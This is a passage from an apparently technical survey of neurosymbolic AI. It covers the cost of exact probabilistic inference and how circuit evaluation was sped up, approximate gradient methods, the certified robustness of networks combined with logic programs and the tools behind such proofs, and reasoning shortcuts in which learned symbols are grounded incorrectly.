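The bigger problem is that the circuit itself can be huge, so a computation linear in its size can still be slow. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit can grow exponentially with the formula. In Maene and colleagues' experiments, the circuit for adding two handwritten numbers had 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers.

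A program can become very large even before compilation. Most systems first write out each rule for every combination of constants its variables can stand for. The recursive path rule has three variables, so a map with 100 towns yields a million copies of it. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) warn that the number of copies can be exponential.

### From days to milliseconds

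In 2023, exact inference looked impractical even for small programs. Li and colleagues timed DeepProbLog, which is exact, against Scallop with top-k proofs on sums of two, three and four single handwritten digits. These are the seconds per epoch, or pass through the training data:

| Digits added | DeepProbLog | Scallop, k = 3 | Scallop, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 21,430 | 72 | 185 |
| Three | 30,898 | 71 | 1,430 |
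| Four | timed out | 77 | 4,329 |

With four digits, DeepProbLog took 40 days to process 4,000 examples. Scallop was faster because it dropped most of the proofs. Keeping ten proofs instead of three made Scallop 56 times slower on four digits, because weighted model counting takes exponentially longer on the larger formulas.

Later measurements suggest that much of DeepProbLog's slowness came from its implementation. When Maene and colleagues timed the sum of two single digits, DeepProbLog took 242 seconds per epoch, about a ninetieth of the earlier figure. The two teams used different set-ups, so their absolute times are hard to compare. In Maene and colleagues' single-digit experiment, Scallop with k = 3 took 52 seconds. For two-digit numbers, DeepProbLog took 323 seconds and Scallop 601, so Scallop's approximation was slower than the exact method.

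Maene and colleagues then replaced DeepProbLog's circuits with their own data structure, KLay. It merges duplicate parts of a circuit and sorts the nodes into layers that each depend only on the layer before, so a graphics processor can compute a whole layer at once. Earlier researchers had concluded that such circuits had too few connections between nodes to run efficiently on graphics processors. With KLay, an epoch took about 2 seconds on an ordinary processor and 1.3 seconds on a graphics processor, for both one-digit and two-digit numbers, and the results remained exact.

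The largest speedup was on a route-finding task with a map of 12 by 12 cells, whose circuit has over a million nodes. A forward and backward pass for 128 examples took 11.5 seconds with the usual node-by-node method on an ordinary processor, and 1.6 milliseconds with KLay on a graphics processor. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so evaluating a circuit of this size is no longer the bottleneck if the circuit can be compiled.

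DeepLog, a framework that compiles several neurosymbolic languages into circuits, uses KLay to evaluate them. Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLog*, give the following times from the 2025 work for adding two numbers, in milliseconds per query:

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.011 | 0.00056 |
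| 2 | 35 | 0.041 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | no result | 196 | 54 |

On two-digit numbers, the graphics processor version is about 23,000 times as fast as DeepProbLog. But going from three digits to four makes it 355 times slower, so with the program written this way, even a very large speedup allows only about one more digit in the same time. These times include running the neural network and the circuit, but not compilation. *XLOG* runs compilation on the graphics processor too, using a parallel version of D4. More processors make compilation faster, but its worst case is still exponential.

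Lobster, the version of Scallop that runs on graphics processors, is on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop across eight applications, and over 100 times as fast in the best case. The gain for a complete training run can be much smaller. On Pathfinder, a task that asks whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image, Biberstein and colleagues report that training time fell from 41 hours to 32. Lobster keeps only one proof per fact, so its results don't show that exact inference scales.

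### Exact inference without a circuit

*EM-NeSy* (2026) points out that a circuit may fail to compile in a reasonable time even though other exact methods still work. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, called DPNL. It tries out values for one symbol at a time and multiplies by their probabilities as it goes, without building a formula or a circuit. After each choice, a helper function called an oracle determines whether the answer is already certain or already impossible. If it is either, the algorithm can stop exploring that branch.

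Suppose an algorithm must find the probability that two two-digit numbers add up to 58, and it checks the last digits first. If those are 3 and 4, the sum must end in 7, so the algorithm can skip all 100 combinations of first digits. This order requires examining about 1,100 pairs of digits instead of 10,000 complete combinations, but the work still grows about tenfold with each extra digit unless the program also stores and reuses intermediate results.

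Valentin and colleagues report that DPNL extends exact inference to tasks that earlier exact methods couldn't handle. They also describe an approximate version with guaranteed error limits. Anyone checking the system must also trust the oracle, because if it wrongly labels a case impossible, the answer loses that case's probability without any warning. Valentin and colleagues prove that the oracles they derive automatically from logic programs are correct, but an oracle that a programmer writes by hand for speed needs its own proof.

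### Can training make do with approximate gradients?

Training uses the probabilities only to get gradients, and gradient descent often tolerates some error. But *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that good gradients are in general no easier to compute than exact probabilities. The derivative for a symbol is the WMC with the symbol fixed as true, minus the WMC with it fixed as false. For the red light, with all symbols independent, this is 0.49 − 0.508 = −0.018. Conversely, a formula's WMC can be read off from a derivative of a slightly changed formula, so computing exact gradients is just as hard as counting.

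The paper proves that approximation is also NP-hard if the relative error may exceed a limit ε with probability at most δ. One approach is to draw random worlds from the network's probabilities and check which ones satisfy the rules. However, the number of samples required grows in proportion to 1/WMC, and an untrained network may almost never produce a satisfying world. In an experiment with four-digit addition, the sampled gradients were useless for roughly the first 700 training steps and became accurate only after exact inference had trained the network to that point.

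The paper's own estimator, WeightME, samples only worlds that satisfy the rules and compares how often a symbol is true in them with the probability the network assigns to it. In the driving example with independent symbols, 59% of satisfying worlds, weighted by probability, contain a red light. The network's probability is 60%, so the gradient lowers it slightly. Finding satisfying worlds requires a solver for an NP-hard problem, but the number of solver calls grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

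The researchers measured how closely several estimates matched the exact gradient's direction at the start of training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. On rules for detecting objects around self-driving cars, WeightME scored 0.955, and treating all conditions as independent scored 0.918. Keeping only the most probable satisfying world (top-k with k = 1) scored 0.609, and max-min scored 0.191. Plain sampling scored 0.006, even with 10,000 samples.

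On harder formulas from model-counting competitions, WeightME averaged between 0.72 and 0.82. The methods that keep the best proofs exceeded the limit of five minutes per gradient on at least one formula in every set. In a test on 33 easy formulas, none of the fast approximations could consistently raise the probability of satisfying the formula, even with 10,000 steps, while D4 solved all 33 exactly. The comparison favors D4 because the researchers selected formulas that exact solvers could handle, but it shows that an approximation isn't automatically faster or safer.

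A compiler can also stop early and use the unfinished circuit. This circuit covers only some of the satisfying worlds, so it gives a lower bound on the probability. *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* (Dierckx et al., 2025) shows that the gradients of such a circuit can be far from the true ones. An AIhub article explaining the work, *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), adds that some gradients can reverse direction.

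This can happen with the driving rules. Suppose the actions are one exclusive choice and the partial circuit covers only the worlds in which the car brakes for a red light or a car in front. The circuit gives 0.7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.644, fairly close to the exact 0.724. But its gradient for the red light is +0.14, while the exact gradient is −0.06. Training would push the network to raise the probability of a red light when the full rules call for lowering it. To correct this, Dierckx and colleagues compile a second partial circuit that gives an upper bound, then use both circuits to calculate gradients within a bounded distance of the true ones. In their experiments, networks trained with circuits from less than 150 seconds of partial compilation generalized as well as or better than networks trained with complete circuits.

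### How the rules connect the symbols

The four-digit limit for addition comes from the way the program is written. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) instead formulates addition column by column, as people do on paper. For column k, the rule is

A + B + (carry from column k − 1) = Y + 10 × (carry to column k + 1),

where A and B are the input digits and Y is the output digit. Each column is connected to the next only through a carry of 0 or 1. With a suitable variable tree, SDDs make use of this chain and scale efficiently with the number of digits.

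Sudoku has no such chain, because every cell is connected to others in its row, column and box. The usual 9 × 9 puzzle has 810 conditions, each stating that two particular cells differ. These rules are easy to read, and a completed board is easy to check, but no existing compiler can build an exact circuit for them. For 6 × 6 boards, the best d-DNNF compilers, such as D4, succeed, but SDD compilers don't. Exact inference can therefore be infeasible even with a small set of rules and few symbols.

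The second claim therefore holds for exact inference when the symbols interact in chains or small groups, but fails for some densely connected programs of modest size. Marra and colleagues counter the view that neurosymbolic systems can't scale by citing protein design, where approximate training handles samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. This is good evidence that rules and learning can work together on large problems, but weaker evidence for checkability, because the training is approximate.

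The effect of an approximation also depends on the rules. The simplest option is to compute the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results as if the conditions were independent. In *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, this worked well for learning digits from Sudoku boards, with close to 99% of symbols correct. It did much worse on arithmetic with longer numbers. Treating columns as independent allows the same carry to be 1 in one column and 0 in its neighbor, which weakens the training signal for the digits.

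The paper's own method, APRICOT, represents the conditions as chains of small matrices, multiplies them together and compresses the result whenever it grows too large. This preserves most of the connections between conditions. APRICOT matched exact inference where that was feasible and still worked on larger problems, although some training runs failed. When the compression minimizes squared error, the error in the final probability also has a computable limit. The limit is absolute, so it is less informative when the probability itself is tiny.

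Some heavily compressed circuits for 9 × 9 Sudoku came close to the true number of valid boards, about 6.67 × 10²¹, because their errors canceled out in the sum. The same circuits were poor at distinguishing valid boards from invalid ones, so a test of an approximate circuit has to include individual boards. The paper recommends stopping the compression once the accumulated error bound passes a set tolerance.

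## Verifying the network and the program together

An exact circuit gives the right probability for the symbols it receives, but those symbols come from a neural network, and a slight change to an image can change the network's output. The fourth claim is that existing tools can verify the network and the program as a single system. Manginas and colleagues tested this for certified robustness to small changes in an image. They measured the size of a change by the largest shift in any one pixel value, so a limit of ε = 0.001 lets every pixel shift by up to 0.001 at the same time.

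### Bounding what a network can output

Infinitely many images lie within such a limit, so a verifier handles them together, as ranges of pixel values. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, starts with a lowest and a highest value for each pixel and works out a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for each output. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all the others, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer.

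The method is sound, so whatever it certifies is robust. It is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a robust network, because it doesn't track how values are related. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. This overestimate builds up over the layers of a network. A failed certification therefore doesn't show that a harmful change exists. Exact methods avoid the overestimate, but exact verification is NP-hard even for a network with no program attached.

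### One graph for the network and the rules

A verifier can treat a logic program compiled into an arithmetic circuit as a few more layers of the network. Manginas and colleagues build the network in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and connect its outputs to the circuit's inputs. They then export everything as one graph in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and pass it to the verifier auto_LiRPA.

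For the driving rules of the previous section, the graph contains two networks and one circuit. Its only output is the probability that the predicted symbols satisfy both rules, and an image counts as robust if this probability stays above 0.5 for every permitted change. The circuit computes

P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front).

Suppose that under all permitted changes to an image, the networks' outputs stay within these ranges:

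| Symbol | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Red light | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Car in front | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648 and an upper bound of 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.152. The upper bound exceeds 1, the maximum for a probability, because it combines a brake probability of 0.9 with an accelerate probability of 0.4, although the last layer of the action network makes the two add up to 1. Replacing "accelerate" with 1 − brake gives a range from 0.792 to 0.963.

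Both ranges lie above 0.5, so the image passes either way. Nearer the threshold, the looseness of the plain bound can change the result. If "brake" could fall to 0.45 and "accelerate" could rise to 0.55, the plain lower bound would be 0.498 and certification would fail, although the probability would never drop below 0.714. More careful arithmetic inside the circuit wouldn't help. Each symbol appears only once in the formula, so intervals already give the exact extremes for four unrelated ranges. The bound is loose because it leaves out the link between braking and accelerating.

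Finding exact extremes is much harder for larger programs. If all symbols but one are held fixed, the circuit's output is a linear function of the remaining symbol, so the extremes occur at corners, where every symbol is at one end of its range. There are 2ⁿ corners for n symbols, or 16 for four symbols. In the driving formula the worst corner is obvious, but in general a symbol can raise the probability in some situations and lower it in others, so an exact search may have to try every corner.

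Before compilation, each corner also requires a weighted model count. Manginas and colleagues show that the combined problem is NP^#P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any search problem in which checking one candidate may require solving a counting problem. Compiling the rules removes the counting, but an NP-hard search remains for every input. The conference version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), sharpens the result by proving that a yes-or-no version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete, meaning it is both NP^PP-hard and in NP^PP. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all candidates pass a test, and an oracle for it is as powerful here as one for #P. Interval bound propagation avoids the NP-hard search because it needs only one pass through the graph.

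### Digit sums and road scenes

In their first experiment, Manginas and colleagues attached addition programs of increasing size to a network that reads 98% of single MNIST digits correctly. They compared intervals throughout with a hybrid method, which uses intervals for the network and an optimization solver to find the exact extremes through the program. At ε = 0.001, the two methods certified these shares of the test examples:

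| Digits added | Intervals throughout | Exact bounds through the program |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| Three | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| Four | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| Five | 76.67% | 78.31% |

An example counts only if the predicted sum is correct. At 98% accuracy per digit, the network reads every digit correctly in about 96% of pairs and 90% of groups of five, so ordinary misreadings explain part of the decline. Exact bounds through the program recover less than two percentage points even with five digits.

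That small gain took much more computing time. At ε = 0.01, the solver couldn't finish any example with five or six digits in 72 hours, while the interval method completed every experiment on a single processor thread. Manginas and colleagues also tried Marabou, a widely used exact verifier, but it couldn't process the combined graph because it doesn't support some of the operations. On the digit network alone, it took an average of 314 seconds per image.

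The second experiment applied the driving rules to a dataset of 3,143 frames from dashcam videos, all chosen because the car's actual behavior obeyed the rules. One network detected red lights and stationary cars with 97.2% accuracy, and the other predicted whether the car was moving or stopped with 96.3% accuracy. Certification took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

| Largest change to a pixel value (ε) | Frames certified |
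|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, neighboring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image differ by about 0.004. Two different 8-bit images therefore can't be within 0.001 of each other, so the certificates cover sensor noise too faint for such an image to record. They don't cover rain, glare or a different camera angle.

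The zero in the last row means that the method proved nothing at that size, but the networks may still be robust there. Computing exact bounds through the rules barely changed the results on the road scenes, where the circuit is small and the networks are large, so most of the looseness in the bounds must come from the networks. Manginas and colleagues expect much larger changes to be certifiable with certified training, which optimizes a network to be easy to verify.

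All of these networks learned directly from labeled symbols, the digit network from 60,000 labeled digits and the road networks from labeled frames, and the rules were added only afterwards. Verification therefore needs a compiled program behind the network, but the network doesn't have to be trained through that program. The results don't show whether networks trained through a program are easier or harder to certify.

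The road certificates are also limited because they relate the predicted symbols to the predicted action, and neither has to match the real scene. Suppose the detector misses a red light, giving both "red light" and "car in front" a probability of 0.01, while the action network gives accelerating a probability of 0.99. The circuit returns 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, so the system passes easily even though the car drives through the red light. Such joint mistakes are plausible because both networks receive the same image and were trained on the same frames. A system that always brakes also passes, whatever is on the road.

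### Specifications that refer to the real world

Ideally, a specification would refer to the red light itself. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that this is difficult because it would require describing every possible position, shape and angle of a stop sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need machine learning to detect one. They propose training a second network, the specification network, to recognize stop signs. The specification then requires the driving network to slow the car down whenever the specification network detects a stop sign.

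The road experiment similarly checks one network's output against another's. Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks. This reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but the proof still depends on whether the specification network recognizes stop signs, because the rule would be true in every case if that network never detected one.

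Xie and colleagues' verifier extends Marabou to handle several networks at once. They tested it on very small networks, most with hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons, and shrank the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. One property required a classifier to name a class whenever the specification network detected it, for every possible input. All the traffic-sign classifiers satisfied it, which they attribute to the low resolution. For the digit classifiers, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

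Counterexamples can help with debugging, but a search over all possible images tends to return random noise. Xie and colleagues therefore used another network to restrict the search to inputs resembling the training data. The counterexamples then looked much more like digits.

The problem is easier when a network's inputs already have a physical meaning. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a specification language for programs that contain neural networks. Its example is a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road six meters wide. A small network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the center line and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

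The proof needs only one fact about the network. Let x be the current reading, y the previous one and c(x, y) the network's output. The requirement is

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

The number 1.25 follows from the car's equations of motion. They give the car's next position as the change in wind, minus twice the current sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus c(x, y) + 2x − y. The wind contributes at most 1 and the sensor errors at most 0.75, so if c(x, y) + 2x − y stays below 1.25, the car stays less than 3 meters from the center. The next reading is then below 3.25, and the same argument applies to every later step.

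Proving the whole result takes two kinds of software. An interactive theorem prover, in which a person builds a proof and the software checks each step, works well for the argument about motion, but the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had only a few hundred neurons. Specialized solvers can handle larger networks but can't express the argument about motion.

The two kinds of software also describe the network differently. The argument is in meters, while the network receives numbers scaled so that −4 to 4 meters becomes 0 to 1, and a reading of 3.25 meters becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the scaled numbers with proofs about the physical quantities. Rewriting a specification by hand is impractical for an image network, which may have tens of thousands of inputs. In Vehicle, the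 user writes the specification once, in meters, and the compiler translates it into a loss function for training, queries for Marabou and code for a theorem prover.

At first, Vehicle worked with only one theorem prover, Agda. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) added support for three more and proved the car's safety in all four. It also verified a medical device with a neural controller, using differential equations to model how the device changes continuously. Both guarantees hold for unlimited time, whereas tools that automatically calculate which states a system can reach usually cover only a fixed period and slow down rapidly as that period gets longer.

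These guarantees are much stronger than those for the road scenes because they concern where the car goes, provided the model of the car and wind is right. But they cover a different kind of system, and the *Vehicle* paper acknowledges that the method is hard to apply to computer vision, where there is no clear definition of correctness to start from. Vehicle also can't pass the probabilistic version of the driving rules to Marabou, because Marabou accepts only linear constraints and the driving circuit multiplies three network outputs together.

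Another option is to change the network itself. Kresse, Yu and colleagues study networks that learn an arrangement of logic gates instead of multiplying by weights (*Logic gate neural networks are good for verification*, 2025). A solver for logical formulas can check these networks directly, including for robustness across all inputs.

### Which tools have to be right

The fourth claim thus holds in a narrow sense. Existing tools can certify a perception network and a logic program together, but so far only for very small changes to the input and, on the road scenes, only relative to the system's own predictions. Chiatti and colleagues, who support the approach, note that guarantees for neural networks often rely on simplified assumptions or procedures that require heavy computation. Every certificate also depends on the correctness of the software that produced it.

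Errors can enter when a network is exported from PyTorch to ONNX. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that an exporter may record only the operations from one run and miss other branches of the program. Mistakes about image padding or the order of dimensions may cause no error message. The verifier then produces a correct proof about a network that differs from the one in use.

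TorchLean defines the network inside Lean, a programming language and theorem prover, and uses the same graph to run, train and verify it. Outside programs can propose bounds, but Lean has to check them before they are accepted. George and colleagues tried this on 30 verification problems for digit-recognition networks. Intervals alone solved none. CROWN, a tighter method that tracks how values depend on shared inputs, solved six. An outside program found bounds for 13, but Lean would still have to check them.

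Rounding is another weak point because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded ones. George and colleagues cite earlier work that exploited numerical errors to refute robustness claims. TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is slow. One stage of training a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with this model. For the 30 digit problems, George and colleagues used the computer's built-in arithmetic, so the proof in Lean assumes that this arithmetic is correct. The proof also doesn't cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

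The verifier can contain bugs. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) warns that attackers could exploit errors even in verifiers designed to be exact. Verifying such large software directly would be nearly infeasible, so she recommends having it output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues used the Farkas lemma, a classical result, to produce such proofs for the verifier Marabou. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, adding suitable multiples of them gives an obvious contradiction. For example, x ≥ 3 and −x ≥ −2 add up to 0 ≥ 1. Finding the multiples can be difficult, but checking them takes only arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker in the theorem prover Imandra, which uses exact numbers, and proved the checker correct.

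Vehicle doesn't yet have this protection. Its theorem prover accepts the compiler's result that the network meets the specification without checking it. Vehicle does store a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

Other researchers have verified the software that computes gradients. *Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-by-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library* (de Vilhena and Pottier, 2023) applies program verification to automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) uses the theorem prover Isabelle to generate code for a rule-based loss and its derivative. TorchLean includes a proof that backpropagation computes the correct derivative of a whole graph if each operation's derivative is correct. The University of Edinburgh reports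 work in progress on *IsaGrad*, a verified system for differentiating computational graphs, which its researchers presented at a workshop in 2026.

These proofs matter most for the first claim, that training follows the written program. They matter less for certification, because a certificate applies to the finished network regardless of how it was trained. A wrong gradient may produce a worse network, but it can't make a sound verifier certify something false. The proofs matter more for certification when the property itself involves a derivative. For example, George and colleagues show that a controller is stable by certifying that a certain quantity keeps decreasing over time.

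Compiling the rules adds a risk that ordinary networks don't have, because the verifier checks only the finished circuit. If the compiler loses a branch, the circuit's probability is too low. This is safe if the property only requires a high probability, although it can make a valid system fail verification. Counting the same world twice is more dangerous because it makes the probability too high. In the earlier example with two routes to a destination, adding and multiplying without compiling the rules gave 0.58, when the exact probability was 0.412. A verifier could correctly prove that this circuit's output stays above 0.5, but the conclusion about the destination would be false.

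The machine-checked equivalence proofs from *XLOG* protect against lost branches. They don't rule out double counting, because the uncompiled formula is equivalent to itself and can still double count. A complete check must also confirm that the branches of every "or" are mutually exclusive (determinism) and that the branches of every "and" share no variables (decomposability). Decomposability is easy to check in any circuit. Determinism can be hard to check in general, but compilers like D4 create each "or" by splitting on a single variable, so a checker only has to find that variable.

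## Whether the learned symbols mean what their names say

The road networks in the previous section learned from frames in which red lights were labeled. But under label supervision, only the correctness of the final answers ties the symbol "red_light" to actual red lights. The fifth claim is that this is enough to ground the symbol correctly.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) define a reasoning shortcut as a case where a system gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but grounds its symbols incorrectly. They think people are likely to overlook the problem because names and meanings do match in ordinary logic programming, where a programmer picks a name and uses it consistently. During training, however, a network that needs ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right may use the first ten for the right digit, whatever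 the programmer called them.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Marconato and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the training set for digit addition contains only two pairs of images. A 4 and a 5 have the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 have the label 5. The network reads each image separately. Here are two networks that fit the data:

| Image shows | Correct network reads | Shortcut network reads |
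|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut network computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. If it assigns probability 1 to its readings, its loss is zero, as it is for the correct network, so training does not push it away from them. The mistake shows only on new pairs, such as a 2 and a 4, for which it outputs 7.

There are many such networks. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of labelling the four images fit the data. Even if each image must get a different digit, 36 remain.

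### Pedestrians read as red lights

More pairs of digits would expose the mistake in the addition example, but no amount of data would expose the mistake in the driving example that Marconato and colleagues use. The rule in that example is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose a network outputs "red light" whenever an image contains either one, and never outputs "pedestrian". The program then gives the same answer as it would with a correct network for every possible image, including images with both a pedestrian and a red light.

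The confusion does no harm until someone changes the rules. Suppose an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that the vehicle may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. During an emergency, a person steps into the road. The network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the program correctly applies the new rule and tells the ambulance to go.

A network can also comply with a rule such as "if there is a pedestrian, brake" by never reporting pedestrians. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes this as a separate kind of shortcut and a particular problem when most of the supervision comes from rules rather than labels.

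### Why unlimited data may not help

The theory of shortcuts starts from conditions that favor the learner. The rules are correct, the labels contain no errors, and there is an unlimited amount of data. Marconato and colleagues add three assumptions about where the data come from:

- The correct answer depends on the image only through the true symbols.
- Each image determines its true symbols, so no digit is so badly written that it could be a 1 or a 7.
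- Each combination of symbols has exactly one answer under the rules.

They also assume that the perception network is flexible enough to learn any function from images to symbols.

Training by maximum likelihood searches for the network that makes the observed labels most probable. Under certain conditions, a network reaches this maximum if and only if its answers match the true answers. If the rules give two combinations of symbols the same answer, a network can report one in place of the other and still reach the maximum. Several networks then have the same likelihood, so comparing likelihoods cannot identify the correct one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes the training objective as "blind to semantic correctness at the concept level".

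To count the shortcuts, one can ignore the images and look only at what a network does to the symbols. Let α be a mapping that takes each true combination of symbols g to the combination that the network reports, and let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for g. The number of shortcuts is

Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The sum runs over all mappings α that the network could learn. The bracket is 1 if the mapping leaves every answer unchanged and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the correct mapping, so any result above zero means shortcuts exist.

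If the training data cover every combination and the network can learn any mapping, the mappings that give correct answers can be counted one answer at a time. When M combinations share an answer, the network can output any of the M for each of them, which gives M^M possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the answers. In the driving example, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ = 27 mappings, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If we add a symbol for a green light, and the car may go only when the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, then seven of the eight combinations mean "stop" and the number of mappings rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

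This formula covers networks that always misread a given combination in the same way. A network could also split its probability between readings, for example by calling each pedestrian a red light with probability 0.5. With exact probabilistic inference, every shortcut of this second kind is a mixture of shortcuts that the formula counts. So if the count is zero, there are no shortcuts of either kind, and every network that reaches maximum likelihood has correctly grounded symbols.

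Marconato and colleagues point out that the count doesn't depend on how a system combines probabilities, as long as it follows ordinary logic when the symbols are certain. Scallop's provenances meet this condition. Replacing an approximation with exact inference therefore leaves all of these shortcuts in place.

### When answers are enough to learn the symbols

The number of wrong mappings that still give correct sums depends heavily on the design of the perception network. If one unrestricted network takes both digits in an addition problem and outputs a pair, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ such mappings, even with every possible pair in the training data. For instance, the network can output (5, 4) or (9, 0) for (4, 5), because all three pairs add up to 9. If the network instead classifies each image separately, the count is zero, because some training pairs show the same digit twice.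 When both images are 4s and the label is 8, the network must classify them the same way, so it can only classify each as 4.

In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) turn the argument about doubles into a general condition. They consider a single classifier that reads M inputs separately, each drawn independently from the same source. They call a task learnable if, for any distribution of inputs, enough examples bring the symbol error below any chosen limit with high probability. A task is learnable if and only if its rule gives different answers for (a, a, …, a) and (b, b, …, b) whenever a and b differ, a condition they call M-unambiguity.

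The condition is necessary because, in the worst case, the data contain only one kind of image. If the network misreads it and still gets the right answer, no further example can reveal the mistake. Sums and products of digits satisfy the condition. The exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, doesn't, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. As in the earlier example with two coins, the network can get every answer right while misreading every symbol.

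Wang and colleagues also show that, in general, the error in the symbols shrinks at least as fast as the M-th root of the error in the answers, where M is the number of inputs. With two inputs and wrong answers in 0.01% of cases, the symbol error could still be on the order of 1%. The guarantee is stronger for sums, where the symbol error shrinks in proportion to the answer error, because changing a single digit always changes the sum. Products lack this property because when one factor is 0, the label contains no information about the others.

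In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) object that M-unambiguity assumes the same symbol can appear in every position, which the rules often forbid. A row of a Sudoku, for example, never contains the same digit twice. He and Li instead group images that show the same symbol and consider the possible ways to name the groups. They prove that the task is learnable if and only if exactly one naming makes all the training labels come out right. In an addition task, the label for 0 + 0 determines which group is 0, the label for 0 + 1 then determines which group is 1, and so on.

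If several namings fit, He and Li show that the expected symbol error is at most d/L in the limit of unlimited data, where L is the number of symbols and d is the number on which the namings disagree. These results assume that the network treats all images of the same symbol alike. A network that can memorize individual images could read one 4 as a 3 and another as a 7, whichever fits the label. He and Li prove that such a network can fit the answers and still get symbols wrong whenever some answer has more than one explanation, which is true of addition. Even if a task has no shortcuts in theory, a very flexible network trained on a small dataset may therefore still get symbols wrong.

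### How bad a shortcut can get

*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measures the severity of reasoning shortcuts by "shortcut risk", which is the loss the network would have if its symbols were graded directly, minus its training loss on the answers. The paper relates this risk to the complexity of the rules, defined as the average number of symbol combinations that a label rules out. If all digits are equally common, the sum of two digits rules out an average of 93.3 of the 100 possible pairs. It would have to rule out 99 to identify the pair every time.

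Yang and colleagues prove that shortcut risk has no upper bound whenever the rules fall short of that maximum and the network is unrestricted. Some network will then have zero loss on the answers and infinite loss on the symbols. Because the loss is logarithmic, it becomes infinite if the network misreads even one kind of image with complete certainty. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that most symbols are wrong.

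They can bound the risk if the network is restricted. The bound on the expected risk is

½ ln(C − D) + γ,

where C is the number of combinations, D is the complexity of the rules and γ depends on the restriction. One option is to forbid overconfidence by requiring that the highest probability the network assigns is at most η times the lowest. In that case γ = ln η + ½ ln C.

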